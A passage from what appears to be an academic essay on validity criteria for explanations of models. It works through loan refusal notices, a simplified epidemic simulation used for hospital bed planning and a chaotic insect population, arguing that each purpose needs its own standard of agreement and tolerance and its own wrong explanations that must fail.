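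We can only test for wrong explanations that we have thought of, so it makes sense to start with the ones that would do the most harm. One purpose of the lending notices is to discourage discrimination, so a tester could build a model that rejects people partly because of their sex and check whether the procedure lists sex as a reason. If it lists income instead, the procedure fails the test, however high its average score.

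Another reply is to report results under several standards, which is useful when the person testing an explanation doesn't know who will use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate data when different people produce and use them. A producer can still report how accurate the data are in various respects and let each user decide what matters.

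But several scores aren't enough to make a decision. We can see from the first row of the table (0, 19 and 14) that explanation A predicts the effect of removing one feature and that its top two features are not enough on their own. A lender whose notice has room for two features still couldn't tell from these scores which two to include. Averaging the scores wouldn't help, because they measure different things on different scales. Reporting several standards also gives an author more chances to claim that an explanation passed, unless the author listed them all beforehand and reports the failures too.

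So no single safeguard is enough. Checking that wrong explanations fail is the most useful, since only this check shows whether passing is evidence that an explanation is right, but it works best when the author couldn't adjust the standard afterwards. None of the safeguards determines whose purpose should count, so a notice could meet a standard that suits the lender and still be useless to the applicant.

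### A choice for three different targets

Suppose the applicant with the interacting factors wants to know what would get her approved, a hospital wants a simple formula to replace a slow epidemic simulation, and a farmer wants to understand an insect population that follows the logistic map. Each needs a different validity criterion.

| | Refused loan | Random epidemic simulation | Chaotic insect population |
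|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Approved or refused | Highest number of beds in use | Population each week, and whether it is above 0.75 |
| Domain | Her application and the corrections she could make | Each policy under discussion | Starting values that the farmer might measure |
| Agreement | Pointwise | Distributional, in the upper tail | Path at first, then frequencies and pairs |
| Tolerance | None | 10 beds at the 95th percentile | 0.1 on the path, a few percentage points on frequencies |
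| Wrong explanation that must fail | Names real factors but misses an easier correction | Right average, too little variation | Independent random draws |

The applicant has a risk score of 9.5. Suppose the lender approves scores of 6 or less. She could correct or leave each of her four factors, which makes 16 versions of her application. She might take the notice to mean that the lender would approve her only if she corrected both her late payments and her recent applications. That reading would be wrong for nine of the 16 versions, because correcting either her credit history or her credit use would also be enough. An explanation that included these two alternatives would be right for all 16. Frequencies wouldn't help her, since she will make only a few changes to one application. The law doesn't require the lender to tell her this much, so the standard she needs is stricter than the legal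 one.

For the hospital, no run of the simulation corresponds to a particular result from the formula, so only a distributional test is possible. Suppose the simulated peak follows a bell curve with an average of 200 beds and a standard deviation of 40. To have enough beds in 95% of runs, the hospital needs 266. A formula with the same average but a standard deviation of 10 would recommend 216, and the hospital would run out of beds in about a third of runs. This formula would pass a test of averages, as did the model in which action b was safe.

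The hospital also has to run the simulation enough times. If the formula's 95th percentile is correct, the hospital would need about 600 runs per policy for an 80% chance of showing that the formula and the simulation agree to within 10 beds. With batches of only 50 runs, the 95th percentiles of two batches from the same simulation would often differ by more than 10 beds. If the hospital also wants to know how long a shortage would last, it has to compare the probabilities of whole sequences, because the peak doesn't contain that information.

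The farmer needs a different standard for next week than for next year. The error doubles each week on average, so if he can measure the population to within 0.01 (on the map's scale from 0 to 1), the error reaches about 0.1 after three weeks. For those three weeks he can expect an explanation to follow the actual path to within 0.1. After that, he would reject the true rule if he required it to match the path.

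To decide how much insecticide to buy for the year, he only needs to know how often the population goes above 0.75, and independent random draws would get this right. But they would mislead him about whether his sprayer can be out of action the week after an outbreak, because they allow two outbreaks in a row and the true rule never does.
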